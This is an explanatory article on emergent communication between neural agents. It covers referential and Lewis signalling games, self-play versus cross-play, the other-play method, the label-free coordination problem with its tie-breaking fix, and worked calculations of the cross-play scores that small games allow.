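# Cross-play as the test of communication between independently trained agents

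## Referential games and agents trained together

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies how artificial agents learn to signal to one another without being given a language. Researchers give two or more agents, usually neural networks, a task that requires information only one of them has, let them exchange symbols, and reward them when they succeed. The symbols mean nothing at the start, but after enough rounds they usually carry information, at least between the agents that trained together. Pairing agents from separate training runs tests whether an outsider could also understand the symbols.

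The field's standard task is the referential game, in which a sender and a receiver cooperate. The sender sees a target and sends a message, and the receiver must identify the target from that message. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of data from emergent languages, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of this game, a large number for a field of modest size.

### One round of the game

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe a typical round. The sender observes a target object, such as a picture, that it has to convey to the receiver. It sends a message, a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver, which has not seen the sender's observation, gets the message and a handful of candidate objects. One candidate matches the target, and the others are distractors. The receiver picks a candidate, and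 both agents receive a reward based on the choice, commonly 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In the notation of *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), the game draws a target t from a set of objects and shows it only to the sender, which produces a message m. The receiver sees m and a candidate set {o₁, …, o_K} that contains the target and K − 1 distractors in random order. It returns an index i, and the round succeeds if oᵢ = t. Without the random order, a message could identify the target by its position alone. A protocol consists of the sender's mapping from intents to messages and the receiver's mapping back.

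Most published variants change what each side sees. In Kim's experiments the sender and the receiver look at different pictures of the same kind of thing, so the sender has to communicate the category and cannot just describe pixels. Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, gave the sender photographs of mammals and the receiver written descriptions of them, and let the two exchange messages in both directions for up to ten steps. In a reconstruction version, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must output the object's attributes.

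All of these descend from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1969. Lewis wanted to explain convention, and he began with coordination problems, in which people can succeed together in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it persists because nobody gains by departing from it while the others conform.

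Lewis used signalling games to explain meaning. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the basic model. Nature picks a state, the sender sees it and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Their interests coincide, so neither has a reason to deceive the other. If the act always matches the state, the players have what Lewis called a signalling system.

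### Training two networks on one reward

Game theorists mostly asked which protocols are stable. Around 2016 and 2017, machine-learning researchers began training neural networks to find protocols by trial and error. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time to improve a score. The researchers trained two networks together, using a score that depended on both.

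The receiver is easier to train than the sender. The correct candidate is known after each round, so the receiver can learn from the right answer, as an image classifier does. Its loss is −log p(t | m, candidates), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true target t after receiving message m. Reducing this loss makes the receiver more likely to interpret that message correctly next time.

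No message is correct in advance, so the sender has no right answer to copy. A message is also a discrete choice, so the receiver's error can't be passed back through the network in the usual way. A common remedy is REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards rather than from examples). The sender minimises −R log π(m | t), where R is the reward and π(m | t) is the probability that it sends message m for target t. After a success, R = 1 and the update makes the same message more likely for the same target. After a failure, R = 0 and the term vanishes. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, train their speakers with exactly this rule, so a speaker learns nothing from a failed round. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, recommend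 subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from R to make learning less noisy. A failure then makes the message less likely.

Other set-ups tie the two agents more closely by using Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the sender's discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training so the receiver's error can flow back into the sender. In effect, the pair becomes a single network with a narrow layer of symbols in the middle. This makes training more stable, but Rita and colleagues consider it less realistic because the agents learn "as if they were mentally connected". By contrast, Toquebiau and colleagues let agents share only the symbols and the feedback on each round, and each agent updates its own weights separately.

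This difference matters less than it seems for communication between independently trained agents. Under all of these methods, the sender is rewarded according to how its current partner reads the message, and the receiver learns to read whatever its current partner sends. No term in the objective depends on how any other agent would read the message. A larger population gives each agent more partners, but they all train together. Toquebiau and colleagues' populations can converge on shared symbols, measured as the chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene, but both agents come from the same population.

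### Cheap talk and arbitrary codes

The messages in a standard referential game are cheap talk, meaning that sending them carries no penalty and they affect the outcome only through what the receiver infers from them. Any symbol therefore works as well as any other. This is not true of the movements of a robot that signals with its arm, because some use more energy than others.

So no protocol is the only good one. If a sender and receiver understand each other, swapping the same symbols in both their codes leaves them understanding each other just as well. Skyrms makes this point for Lewis's game, where any permutation of the signals in a signalling system gives another signalling system, so the meaning of a signal is purely conventional. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) make it for neural networks in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, and add that although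 the permuted protocols earn the same reward, a sender using one permutation is incompatible with a receiver using another. Kim uses the word "idioglossia", meaning a private language, for codes that develop this way and that outsiders cannot understand.

The smallest example has two intents, "red box" and "blue box", and two messages, 1 and 2. Two codes work. In code X, 1 means red and 2 means blue. Code Y reverses this. Suppose one training run produces a pair of agents that uses X, and another produces a pair that uses Y.

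| | Receiver X (1 = red, 2 = blue) | Receiver Y (1 = blue, 2 = red) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender X (red → 1, blue → 2) | 100% | 0% |
| Sender Y (red → 2, blue → 1) | 0% | 100% |

The agents in each pair play perfectly with the partner they trained with. But when sender X is paired with receiver Y and the target is the red box, X sends 1 and Y picks blue. When the target is the blue box, X sends 2 and Y picks red. Y is wrong every time, so it would do better by ignoring the message and guessing. Inspecting either agent's own training record would not reveal a defect.

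A little algebra shows how a pair ends up with one code or the other. Let p be the probability that the sender follows code X in a given round, and q the probability that the receiver reads by code X. They succeed when both use X or both use Y, so the chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Untrained agents have p and q near ½ and succeed about half the time. Success improves at a rate of 2q − 1 as p rises, so if the receiver leans even slightly towards X (q a little above ½), the sender gains by moving towards X too. Success improves at a rate of 2p − 1 as q rises, so the sender's move gives the receiver reason to move further towards X, and this continues until p = q = 1. If the first lean is towards Y, both agents move to p = q = 0 in the same way. Success is certain at either end, and if one agent then changed its code alone, success would fall from 100% to 0%. The random starting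 weights and chance in the first few rounds decide which end a run reaches.

Some runs of larger games end in neither of these ways. Skyrms reports that in the game with two equally likely states, a standard model of evolution (which can also serve as a limiting case of reinforcement learning) leads to a signalling system from almost every starting point. With unequal probabilities, or with three states, some starting points lead to "pooling", in which the sender uses the same signal for several states and information is lost. Pooling is a failure of learning that lowers the pair's own score, whereas the mismatch between X and Y does not affect that score.

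Self-play means training agents together, or scoring an agent with its own training partner. Cross-play means scoring an agent with a partner from a separate training run, with no further learning. The "self" in self-play refers to the pair, since the sender and the receiver are usually different networks. In the table above, the self-play scores are on the diagonal and the cross-play scores are in the other cells.

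Two runs may arrive at the same code by luck. If each run is equally likely to end in X or Y, a sender and a receiver from different runs share a code half the time, so their average score over many pairings is 50%, no better than guessing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a physical example in which robots learn by self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right, then crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs. With more intents and messages, the number of possible codes grows quickly and a lucky match becomes less likely.

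### The same game as a Dec-POMDP

Work on cross-play usually models its games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents act in the same world, each with only a partial view of it, and all receive the same reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists its components as a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the observations each agent may receive and their probabilities, and the reward. A horizon or a discount factor determines how far ahead rewards count.

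A referential game is a very small Dec-POMDP. The state includes the intent and the arrangement of the candidates. The sender observes the intent, and its action is to send a message. The receiver observes the message and the candidates, and its action is to choose a candidate. Both then get the same reward. The receiver needs the message because it cannot observe the intent.

A policy is an agent's rule for acting on what it has observed so far. Amato calls one agent's rule a local policy and the set of all agents' rules a joint policy. Self-play training searches for a joint policy that earns a high reward. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the usual result as arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. Cross-play pairs the sender's local policy from one joint policy with the receiver's from another. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a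 training method whose separately trained agents cooperate the first time they meet. When the whole task is to convey an intent, the problem is called zero-shot communication.

The framework also shows how much help agents get when they train together. Under the most common arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, agents may use any information while they learn but only their own observations afterwards. Bullard and colleagues train their pairs this way, and the learning signal passes directly from receiver to sender, through a channel that two agents trained independently never had between them.

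### Agents from different developers

A private code did little harm when one laboratory trained both agents in a conversation, but software agents now increasingly deal with agents built by others. Under Agent2Agent, an open standard, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its capabilities and how to contact it, so that agents from other frameworks and vendors can find it and delegate tasks to it. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and it runs in production in supply chains and financial services. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats it as an open research question whether independently developed agent systems can cooperate reliably.

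A common message format solves only part of the problem. In the two-box example, every agent accepts the messages 1 and 2, but agents that were not trained together still fail. The networks in a classical referential game start with no shared language, whereas most agents now in commercial use run on language models, which start with a human language in common. Results from small networks therefore cannot replace tests on language-model agents. *GlossoGen* (2026) extends the study of emergent language to such agents.

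*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different owners. In its examples, relatives' agents plan a shared holiday, agents for two legal teams draft one contract, and agents of competing firms divide up a supply chain. No single owner has authority over all the agents in any of these cases. In its software example, two agents can edit the same code. They may produce a conflict that the tools detect, or one may silently overwrite the other's work. The worst outcome, according to *MPAC*, is a merged version that looks plausible but is inconsistent in meaning.

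## Defining success for agents trained separately

Companies whose agents will one day meet may be unable to train them together, but they can still agree on some things beforehand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which general training method designers should all adopt if their agents will have to cooperate in games nobody can list in advance. Because the games are unknown, the designers cannot settle how the agents should behave in any particular one. Hu and colleagues had in mind cases such as self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have to deal with each other in new traffic situations every day.

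A method of this kind is a learning rule, which takes a game and returns a policy for each agent in it. Self-play training is one example. Zero-shot coordination evaluates the rule rather than the individual agents, which are samples of what the rule produces. In the two-box game, codes X and Y are equally good, but a rule that returns X in half its runs and Y in the other half is flawed.

To score a rule, a tester runs it twice on the same game, independently. Let π and π′ be the two joint policies, with subscripts for the two roles, and let J be the expected reward of the agents that play. The rule's cross-play score is the average, over many such pairs of runs, of

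½ J(π₁, π′₂) + ½ J(π′₁, π₂).

Each run trains a team, but only one member of that team plays in each of these games. The self-play score J(π₁, π₂) does not appear in the formula, so a rule that lowers the reward between training partners can still score higher if it raises the reward between separately trained agents. *Expected Return Symmetries* defines the score this way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does the same for separate runs of one algorithm, and adds a second measure for agents from two different algorithms.

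### What the designers may share

The problem only makes sense if it is clear what the designers can settle in advance. In the version that Hu and colleagues set out, the division is roughly this:

| Designers may share | Designers may not share |
|---|---|
| The game's dynamics and rewards | Names for its actions, observations and states |
| A general learning rule | The policies that the rule produces |
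| The knowledge that every partner is also built to meet strangers | Joint training, or records of how a partner behaves |

The learning rule has to be general because designers could otherwise build an agreed policy into it. For example, a rule that always returns one chosen policy for a particular game would get a perfect cross-play score in that game. *Expected Return Symmetries* therefore excludes methods tailored to a single game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) keep this condition in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, where agents cannot share policies but can agree beforehand on a "game-agnostic learning rule".

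The standard problem makes the strong assumption that the game is common knowledge, meaning that every designer knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that for agents trained by reinforcement learning, this amounts to giving every designer an exact copy of the same simulator. Designers who do not know each other could hardly arrange that. The paper gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers that arrive at an earthquake site with different sensors and slightly different models of the place.

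In Anwar and colleagues' version of the problem, each agent trains on its own distorted copy of the game and then plays the true one. The designers share only the range of possible games and the statistics of the distortions. Anwar and colleagues show that this is the old problem in a larger game, in which the true game is a hidden part of the state and each agent's distorted copy is a private observation. Existing training methods therefore still apply. This version still assumes common knowledge, but of the distribution that the game comes from rather than of the game itself.

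### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that needs no communication. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers give a reward of 1 and nothing else distinguishes them, the strangers can only pick at random, and their average reward is 1/10 = 0.1.

Suppose the reward for both agents pulling the same lever is 0.9 for one lever and still 1 for each of the other nine. Separately trained agents that aim for the highest reward have to choose among nine identical levers. They match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time.

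Mixing the two approaches does not help. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected reward is

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end. It equals 1/9 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, so the maximum is at x = 1. The odd lever would still be the right choice if it paid only 0.12, because its value to strangers comes mainly from being the only one of its kind.

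Self-play training never finds this answer. Two agents that learn together can settle on any of the nine levers that give the full reward of 1, so choosing the 0.9 lever would only lower their score. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on the game with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents earned 1.0 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play, the method Hu and colleagues developed, earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

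### The other-play objective

Other-play depends on the idea of a symmetry, which is a relabelling of a game's actions, observations and states that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. If φ is the relabelling, then for the dynamics this means

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Matching equations hold for the rewards and the observations. In the lever game, swapping two levers that both pay 1 is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards would change. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine equal levers, and all of them leave the odd lever where it is.

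Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks instead for the joint policy with the highest

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where E_φ is an average over all the symmetries, each equally likely. The partner plays the same policy, but under a random relabelling that the agent cannot predict.

If both agents' policy is to pull lever 3, one of the nine levers that pay 1, a random relabelling makes the partner's "lever 3" equally likely to be any of the nine, so the pair earns 1/9 on average. If both agents pull the 0.9 lever, relabelling cannot move the partner to another lever, and the pair earns 0.9. Other-play therefore selects the 0.9 lever without needing an explicit rule that favours unique levers.

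In training, each agent receives its own random relabelling of the environment at the start of every episode and acts in that version. This works with any self-play method, as long as someone supplies the symmetries. It also works in much larger games, and Hu and colleagues used it to raise cross-play scores in the card game Hanabi.

Hu and colleagues also argue that designers should want to agree on other-play. Without labels, a learning rule cannot favour a policy over a relabelled copy of it, so over many runs it will produce every copy equally often. The best a rule can do is choose the policy whose copies work best together, and the other-play objective measures how well they do so. Hu and colleagues conclude that other-play is the best "meta-equilibrium", meaning a choice of learning rules from which no designer gains by switching alone.

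The definition needs the word "best" because self-play is also a meta-equilibrium in the lever game. If the other designer uses self-play, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing, while one that pulls any of the other nine levers earns 1/9 on average. Neither designer gains by abandoning self-play unilaterally, even though both would earn about eight times as much if they abandoned it together. This is why the problem lets designers agree on a rule. It is also why an other-play agent is not guaranteed to do well with a partner whose designer never joined the agreement.

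### Ad hoc teamwork and focal points

Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, studies agents that must cooperate with teammates that may not have been built to play with strangers. Its standard example is a robot that joins an existing team to play football. The newcomer usually has time to watch its teammates and adapt, whereas an agent in the pure zero-shot problem does not.

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can have opposite answers even when no agent adapts. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues) considers an ad hoc agent that trains against a population of self-play agents in the lever game. Its partners are spread over the nine levers that pay 1, so it learns to pick among those nine at random. This is a best response to its partners, but it earns only 1/9 on average. In zero-shot coordination, the partners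 are trained by the same rule as the agent, so a good rule can lead all of them to choose the lever that pays 0.9.

The right problem to solve depends on who the agent's partners will be. A designer whose agent must work with products already on the market faces ad hoc teamwork, and the lever game shows that an agent built on the zero-shot assumption could do worse in that setting than a naive one. A group of designers who have not yet trained anything can do better by choosing a rule together. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes ad hoc teamwork as the step researchers commonly expect to take once zero-shot coordination improves.

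People often coordinate with strangers in another way. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. They can both pick a famous landmark, because they know the city and each expects the other to think of the same place. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It stands out because of what it means to the people involved, even though meeting at any street corner would be equally rewarding.

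Focal points need shared labels, which the zero-shot problem removes. One designer's "lever 1" may be another's "lever 7", so a rule like "pick the first lever" doesn't help their agents coordinate. Hu and colleagues describe their problem as coordination without communication, in which the players share no outside associations and can rely only on the structure of the game. The 0.9 lever still stands out because its reward is different, and every designer can see the rewards.

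Bullard and colleagues rule out cognitive hierarchies, another human strategy for referential games. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player at each level of reasoning responds to a player at the level below, and the lowest level acts naively. When messages have no prior meaning, a naive sender's messages carry no information, so the receiver one level up learns nothing from them. The sender above that receiver has no reason to choose one message over another, and the same is true at every higher level.

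Language-model agents complicate this because they read a description of the game in words. Hayler and colleagues treat the wording as an extra source of coordination that earlier agents could not easily exploit. A signal with a meaningful name could act as a focal point if both models interpret the name the same way. Hayler and colleagues also replace the shared training method with a shared text, which they call a "coordination-friendly definition". It states general principles of coordination in plain language, and each agent receives it with its instructions. The text serves the same purpose as a learning rule because it must help in many games without naming the convention for any of them.

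### The label-free coordination game

Hu and colleagues stated the no-labels condition in words and relied on it in their proof. Treutlein and colleagues defined it formally by modeling the designers' choice as a separate game, the label-free coordination game.

It starts from an underlying cooperative game, D, and one designer for each agent in D. Each designer receives a copy of D with the states, actions, observations and players renumbered at random, and applies a learning rule to that copy. The rule returns a joint policy. A translation back into D's original numbering follows, and designer 1 supplies the policy for agent 1, designer 2 the policy for agent 2, and so on. For two agents, the designers' common payoff is

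U(σ₁, σ₂) = E [ J(π⁽¹⁾₁, π⁽²⁾₂) ],

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the learning rules and π⁽¹⁾ and π⁽²⁾ are the translated joint policies. The average runs over the random numberings and over any chance in the training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single rule σ with the highest U(σ, σ), either for one game or for a game drawn at random from a set.

The random numbering enforces the no-labels condition. The rule "always pull lever 3" gains nothing because it picks a different physical lever for each designer. But designers can still use the rule "pull the lever whose reward is unlike the others", which picks the same lever under any numbering.

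Treutlein and colleagues also let a symmetry swap the players, which Hu and colleagues had not done. In their example, a game with two actions, the agents earn 1 if they act differently, lose ½ if both take the first action and lose 1 if both take the second. Agents that train together can divide the roles and earn 1 every time. Separate designers cannot tell which role their agent should take, so all the agents have to follow the same policy. The best such policy takes the first action with probability 4/7 and earns only 1/7 on average. This problem does not arise in referential games, because the sender and the receiver see and do different things, so their roles cannot be confused.

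### Two optimal policies that fail together

An exact definition of the problem let Treutlein and colleagues check whether other-play solves it. They found a counterexample, almost as simple as the lever game, in which it does not.

The two-stage lever game has two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 otherwise. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

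Nothing distinguishes the levers in the first round, so the agents choose at random and match half the time. If they fail to match, they are in a symmetric position again. A rule like "use my lever" or "use yours" doesn't help when both agents follow it, and the best they can expect from the second round is 0. If they do match, they have a lever in common, the one they just pulled, and they can both repeat it or both switch to the other one.

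If both agents follow the same plan, they always win the second round after a match. The expected total is ½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½ for either plan, the highest value that other-play can reach. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always lose the second round after a match, and the expected total falls to ½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
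| Agent repeats | ½ | −½ |
| Agent switches | −½ | ½ |

Other-play cannot distinguish repeating from switching because it applies each relabelling to a whole episode. If the levers swap names, they swap in both rounds, and "the lever we just pulled" still refers to the same lever, so relabelling disrupts neither strategy. Neither is a relabelled copy of the other, so training never pairs an agent that repeats with one that switches. Hu and colleagues implicitly assumed in their proof that the objective has only one best solution.

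The problem appeared in training as well as in theory. Out of 320 other-play runs, 51% learned one plan and 49% learned the other. The average cross-play score was −0.03, close to the 0 expected from an even split. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap that other-play leaves in Hanabi.

The ambiguity disappears in a version with ten levers. Agents that have matched can still repeat their choice, but "switch" now leaves nine levers to choose from, so repeating becomes the only optimal plan. It is also the plan most people would probably call sensible.

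Making relabelling stricter to avoid the ambiguity of too many available conventions can rule out a perfectly good one. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for choosing among equilibria that also ignores labels. When Treutlein and colleagues applied it to the ten-lever version, they found that its symmetries can relabel each round separately. The agents then cannot refer to the lever they have just pulled, so they have to choose at random in both rounds.

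### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues fix other-play by adding a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a number. A designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. The function must lead to the same choice however the game is labeled, and it must never give two incompatible policies the same number.

Their function is an untrained neural network with random weights. It takes a record of a game, rewritten so that the original names of the levers have no effect, and returns a number. A policy's score is the average of this number over many games. All the designers use the same random weights, so they rank the policies in the same order.

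Even if every designer trains with the same random seed, two designers who number the game differently can end up with different plans. Renumbering a game changes the data that training receives, which has much the same effect as choosing a new seed.

Tie-breaking works well on the two-stage game. The average cross-play score rose from −0.03 with a single policy to 0.14 when designers chose between two, 0.48 with four, and 0.50, the theoretical maximum, with eight. A gradual rise is expected because a designer with two candidates has roughly a one-in-four chance of having trained only the plan that the tie-breaking function ranks lower. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem.

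### Why the formal problem misses its aim

Treutlein and colleagues solve the formal problem but argue that it was the wrong one to solve. They tried 20 different sets of random weights for the tie-breaking network, and only 4 selected the plan in which agents repeat their levers after a success. The other 16 had every agent switch levers after a success. All 20 satisfy the formal problem equally well, since the designers agree in each case.

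But this agreement is the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. The designers have agreed on a random function that picks the lever for them. An agent whose designer never received that function cannot work out which lever the others will pull, and neither can a human partner. Independent training was supposed to stand in for people who think a problem through separately and reach the same answer.

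One could defend the formal problem by pointing out that designers often share arbitrary standards. Treutlein and colleagues partly agree. They say the method makes it easy to coordinate across many games if a central authority can recommend one tie-breaking function to everyone. They also allow for tie-breaks based on a bias people already share, such as a preference for simplicity, which would favour repeating.

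Their other example is harder to answer in this way. In the asymmetric lever game, two agents play two rounds much like those above, then a third in which only the first agent has a task. That task has nothing to do with matching levers, but it makes the agents distinguishable. The optimal policies use this difference so that, if the agents fail to match in the first round, one particular agent changes lever and the other keeps the same one. The expected total is 2.

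Which agent should give way is again arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both agents choose at random after a failure, as they do in the two-stage game. If the agents also repeat their choices after a success, this policy earns 1.5. Because 1.5 is less than 2, no optimal solution to the formal problem can learn the policy, and no tie-break can select it. Yet separate runs of plain other-play averaged only 0.90 together in this game, because they followed different plans. Separately trained agents would have scored higher with the 1.5 policy than with plain other-play, which aims for 2 but has no way to make the runs choose the same plan.

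Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, in which designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on "specific implementation details, such as random seeds, parameters, or code". Each designer then implements the ideas independently and trains an agent on a game drawn at random. This definition clearly rules out the shared random network. It probably allows "Prefer the simpler plan", at least if separate programmers would turn it into similar code.

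This definition, however, is no longer exact. Treutlein and colleagues concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and that they have no straightforward way to formalise it. Most later papers also leave that line vague. *Expected Return Symmetries*, for example, says that agents agree on a learning rule and implement it independently, but cannot agree on seeds. A high cross-play score can therefore support a claim of zero-shot coordination, but the reader also has to check what the designers shared.

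### Zero-shot communication

In the games above, agents coordinate their actions, and any communication is a by-product. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes zero-shot communication, in which the agents' only joint task is to convey an intent.

This problem is a special case of zero-shot coordination and has the same restrictions. The designers may know how likely each intent is and what each message costs, but they must not share a codebook. A successful rule must lead every run to a protocol that works with those from all other runs. Bullard and colleagues (2021) treat the search as finished when cross-play comes within a small margin of self-play for a set of independently trained pairs.

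The cross-play score has to match the self-play score and also be above what a receiver could get by guessing, ideally as high as the game permits. In the two-box game, a rule whose receivers ignore every message and guess would score 50% in both self-play and cross-play without any communication.

One of Bullard and colleagues' experiments shows successful communication between separately trained agents. The sender had to convey five intents by choosing among 17 actions, many of which required the same amount of energy. Agents trained by self-play scored 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play scored 0.93 in both cases. As in the lever game, other-play slightly lowers the score between training partners, but it makes the messages understandable to agents from other runs.

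The agents in that experiment could base a protocol on the costs, but some games provide no such basis. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* considers episodes in which several possible referents remain symmetric, such as three identical cups on a table. Removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which cup the agents should talk about or how. The paper's method adds a signal from the episode, the agents' shared attention, to give them a common reference point.

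Small flaws in a protocol also matter more between agents trained separately than between training partners. Bullard and colleagues note that in self-play, a slightly worse protocol reduces the pair's success only slightly. When agents are trained separately, two protocols that each fall a little short of the optimum may give most messages different meanings, and communication can then fail completely.

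## Working out what score a game allows

In the five-intent game that Bullard and colleagues built, self-play agents scored 0.24 with partners from other runs. Judging that result requires knowing the score a receiver could get without reading the message and the best score that separately trained agents could reach. Both depend on the game, and in small games both can be calculated with a little arithmetic.

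### Equally likely intents and free messages

Suppose a game has n equally likely intents and n messages that carry no penalty. A perfect protocol gives every intent its own message. The sender can choose any of n messages for the first intent, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, which makes n! perfect protocols. With two intents there are only two, codes X and Y. With five there are 120, and with ten there are 3,628,800.

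If we draw two of these protocols at random and pair the sender from one with the receiver from the other, the receiver is equally likely to attach the sender's message for any given intent to any of the n intents. The pair therefore succeeds with probability 1/n on every intent, and the average score is 1/n, or 0.20 for five intents. A receiver that ignored the message and guessed would do as well. Spare messages don't change this average, as long as the receiver always picks some intent.

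Scores for individual pairings vary widely around the average. For any five-intent protocol, 44 of the 120 possible partners agree with it on no intents, 45 on one, 20 on two, 10 on three and 1 on all five. (None agrees on exactly four, because if four match, the fifth must too.) A single pairing therefore has more than one chance in three of scoring 0, and about one chance in four of scoring 0.40 or more.

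No learning rule can beat 0.20 in this game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that, without shared labels, the best score any rule can reach equals the highest value of the other-play objective, which scores an agent with randomly relabelled partners. When all messages are free, any message can be swapped with any other. After a random swap, the message received is unrelated to the intent, so the receiver can only guess. Plain other-play may still fall short of the best possible score when two equally good policies are incompatible, as in the two-stage lever game.

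### When some intents are commoner than others

Real intents are rarely equally likely. Bullard and colleagues use a Zipf distribution, in which the r-th most common intent has a frequency proportional to 1/r. For five intents, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 137/60. Dividing each weight by that total gives frequencies of 0.438, 0.219, 0.146, 0.109 and 0.088.

A receiver that always chooses the commonest intent is now right 60/137 of the time, or 0.44. Two unrelated perfect protocols do no better than before. Each intent still has a one-in-five chance of getting through, whatever its frequency, so their average score is

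Σ p(g) × 1/5 = 1/5 = 0.20,

where p(g) is the frequency of intent g. Agents that understand their own partners perfectly therefore do less than half as well with strangers as a receiver that ignores the message. The self-play agents' score of 0.24 looks slightly better than chance beside 0.20, but it is far below the 0.44 available without any communication.

Unequal frequencies alone don't help strangers communicate. With free messages, the ceiling rises from 0.20 to 0.44, but only because guessing has become easier.

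### Cheap signals for common intents

Independently trained agents can communicate when messages also differ in how much energy they take to send. Bullard and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that signals by moving to a spot on a grid, while a camera detects where it stops. Each step uses energy. The designers don't need to agree on a code for the spots, because the distance to each spot is the same for every designer.

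In the two-box game, suppose the target is the red box 75% of the time and the blue box 25% of the time. A correct choice is worth 1, message 1 costs 0.1 and message 2 costs 0.3. Code X uses message 1 for red, and its average cost is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. Code Y uses message 2 for red and costs 0.25 on average. The pairs earn:

| | Receiver X | Receiver Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sender X | 0.85 | −0.15 |
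| Sender Y | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Both codes still convey the intent every time between training partners, but they are no longer equally good. Two designers who each look for the best protocol will both choose X.

The same reasoning works for any number of intents. Suppose intent 1 is commoner than intent 2, so p₁ > p₂, but the sender uses the costlier message for it. If the two costs are c₁ < c₂, exchanging the messages saves

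(p₁c₂ + p₂c₁) − (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(c₂ − c₁),

which is positive. As long as every intent is worth expressing, the best protocol therefore gives the cheapest message to the commonest intent, the next cheapest to the next commonest, and so on. If all the frequencies differ and all the costs differ, there is only one such protocol. If two intents are equally common or two messages equally costly, the saving is zero and the choice between them is arbitrary again.

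Linguists call a similar pattern in human language Horn's rule. Ordinary expressions usually get ordinary interpretations, and roundabout expressions get unusual ones. "Kill" suggests a typical killing, while "cause to die" suggests a less conventional one. Van Rooy's *Signalling games select Horn strategies* takes a model from Prashant Parikh in which a speaker is in either a common situation (probability 0.8) or a rare one (0.2). A short expression can mean either situation, and each situation also has a longer expression that can mean only that one. Success is worth 1 with the short expression and 0.5 with a long one. Using the short expression for the common situation scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average, while using it for the rare one scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

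The worse arrangement is still stable. In the two-box game, a sender using code Y could save 0.2 by switching to message 1 for the red box, but its partner would then pick blue and they would lose the reward of 1. Parikh assumed that speaker and hearer select the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Van Rooy objects that this is not a standard principle in game theory. Economists usually justify such a selection by letting the players talk before the game, which is an odd assumption when the game is meant to explain talking. Zero-shot coordination avoids this objection because the designers do agree on a learning rule beforehand. They can agree to look for the protocol with the highest payoff, although training still has to find it.

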